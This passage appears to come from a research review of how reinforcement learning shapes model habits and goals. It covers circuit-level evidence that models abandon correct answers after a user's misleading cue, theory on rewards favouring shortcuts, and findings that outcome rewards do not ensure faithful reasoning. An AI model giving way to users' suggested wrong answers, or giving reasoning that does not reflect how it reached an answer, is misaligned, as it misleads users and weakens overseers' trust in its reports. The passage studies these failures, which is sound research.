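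The most direct causal evidence comes from *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which studied models that abandon a correct answer after a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that another answer is right. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to their activity without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The relevant heads already existed in the pretrained models, and copying their pretrained query and output weights into the aligned models barely changed this behavior.

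In 12 of 13 tests, the cue raised the probability of the wrong answer more in models taken just after the final reinforcement-learning stage than in those taken just before it, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. On questions with a suggested answer, swapping the before and after models' attention patterns in six middle layers moved the cue's effect on each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level.

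In one of the two models, the first control test did not clearly isolate those layers, because some random sets included another important layer and had similar effects. After Gupta and colleagues excluded that layer, all 20 random sets tested in each model changed the effect by less than 30%. The evidence therefore supports a change in how the model uses an existing circuit. It does not show which training tokens caused the change, and it is unclear why rewarding correct answers would strengthen a habit that makes answers wrong.

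### Which habits and goals reward could strengthen

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards? (2026)* argues mathematically that, in a simplified setting, training makes a reasoning step more likely if it has an advantage given how the model currently completes the rest of the solution. The best step may lack this advantage. For example, the right method might succeed only 20% of the time because the model usually makes a later mistake, while a shortcut succeeds 40% of the time. Training then favours the shortcut, even if the right method could eventually succeed every time.

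The paper constructs a case in which a model learns the task if its initial probability of choosing correctly is high enough, but converges to a poor solution if that probability is too low. The initial probability therefore affects the direction of learning, while the score limits its speed. A behavior that the model shows only sometimes can quickly become more frequent if it gets better results than the alternatives, but one that the model always shows changes slowly, whether it is useful or harmful.

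The same reasoning would apply to a goal if an internal computation steered the model towards some result with near certainty. The policy gradient would give that goal little direct credit for success and little correction for failure. The goal could still strengthen or weaken if it shared features with uncertain choices, and it could receive credit through the uncertain steps used to pursue it. So the calculation gives no general reason to expect confident goals to disappear or grow.

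None of these experiments identifies a goal and follows it through training. The misleading-cue study comes closest because it traces a habit to a circuit, but the habit is a way of answering multiple-choice questions and need not involve a lasting goal. The planning studies measure phrases that announce a plan, but those phrases may not determine the answer.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning (2026)* distinguishes whether a reader can check the written reasoning from whether the answer depends on it, and concludes that rewarding correct answers does not ensure either. A small amount of supervised training on good reasoning improved both, and they improved further during the reinforcement learning that followed. The reasoning a model already uses when reinforcement learning begins therefore seems to partly determine what the reward strengthens.
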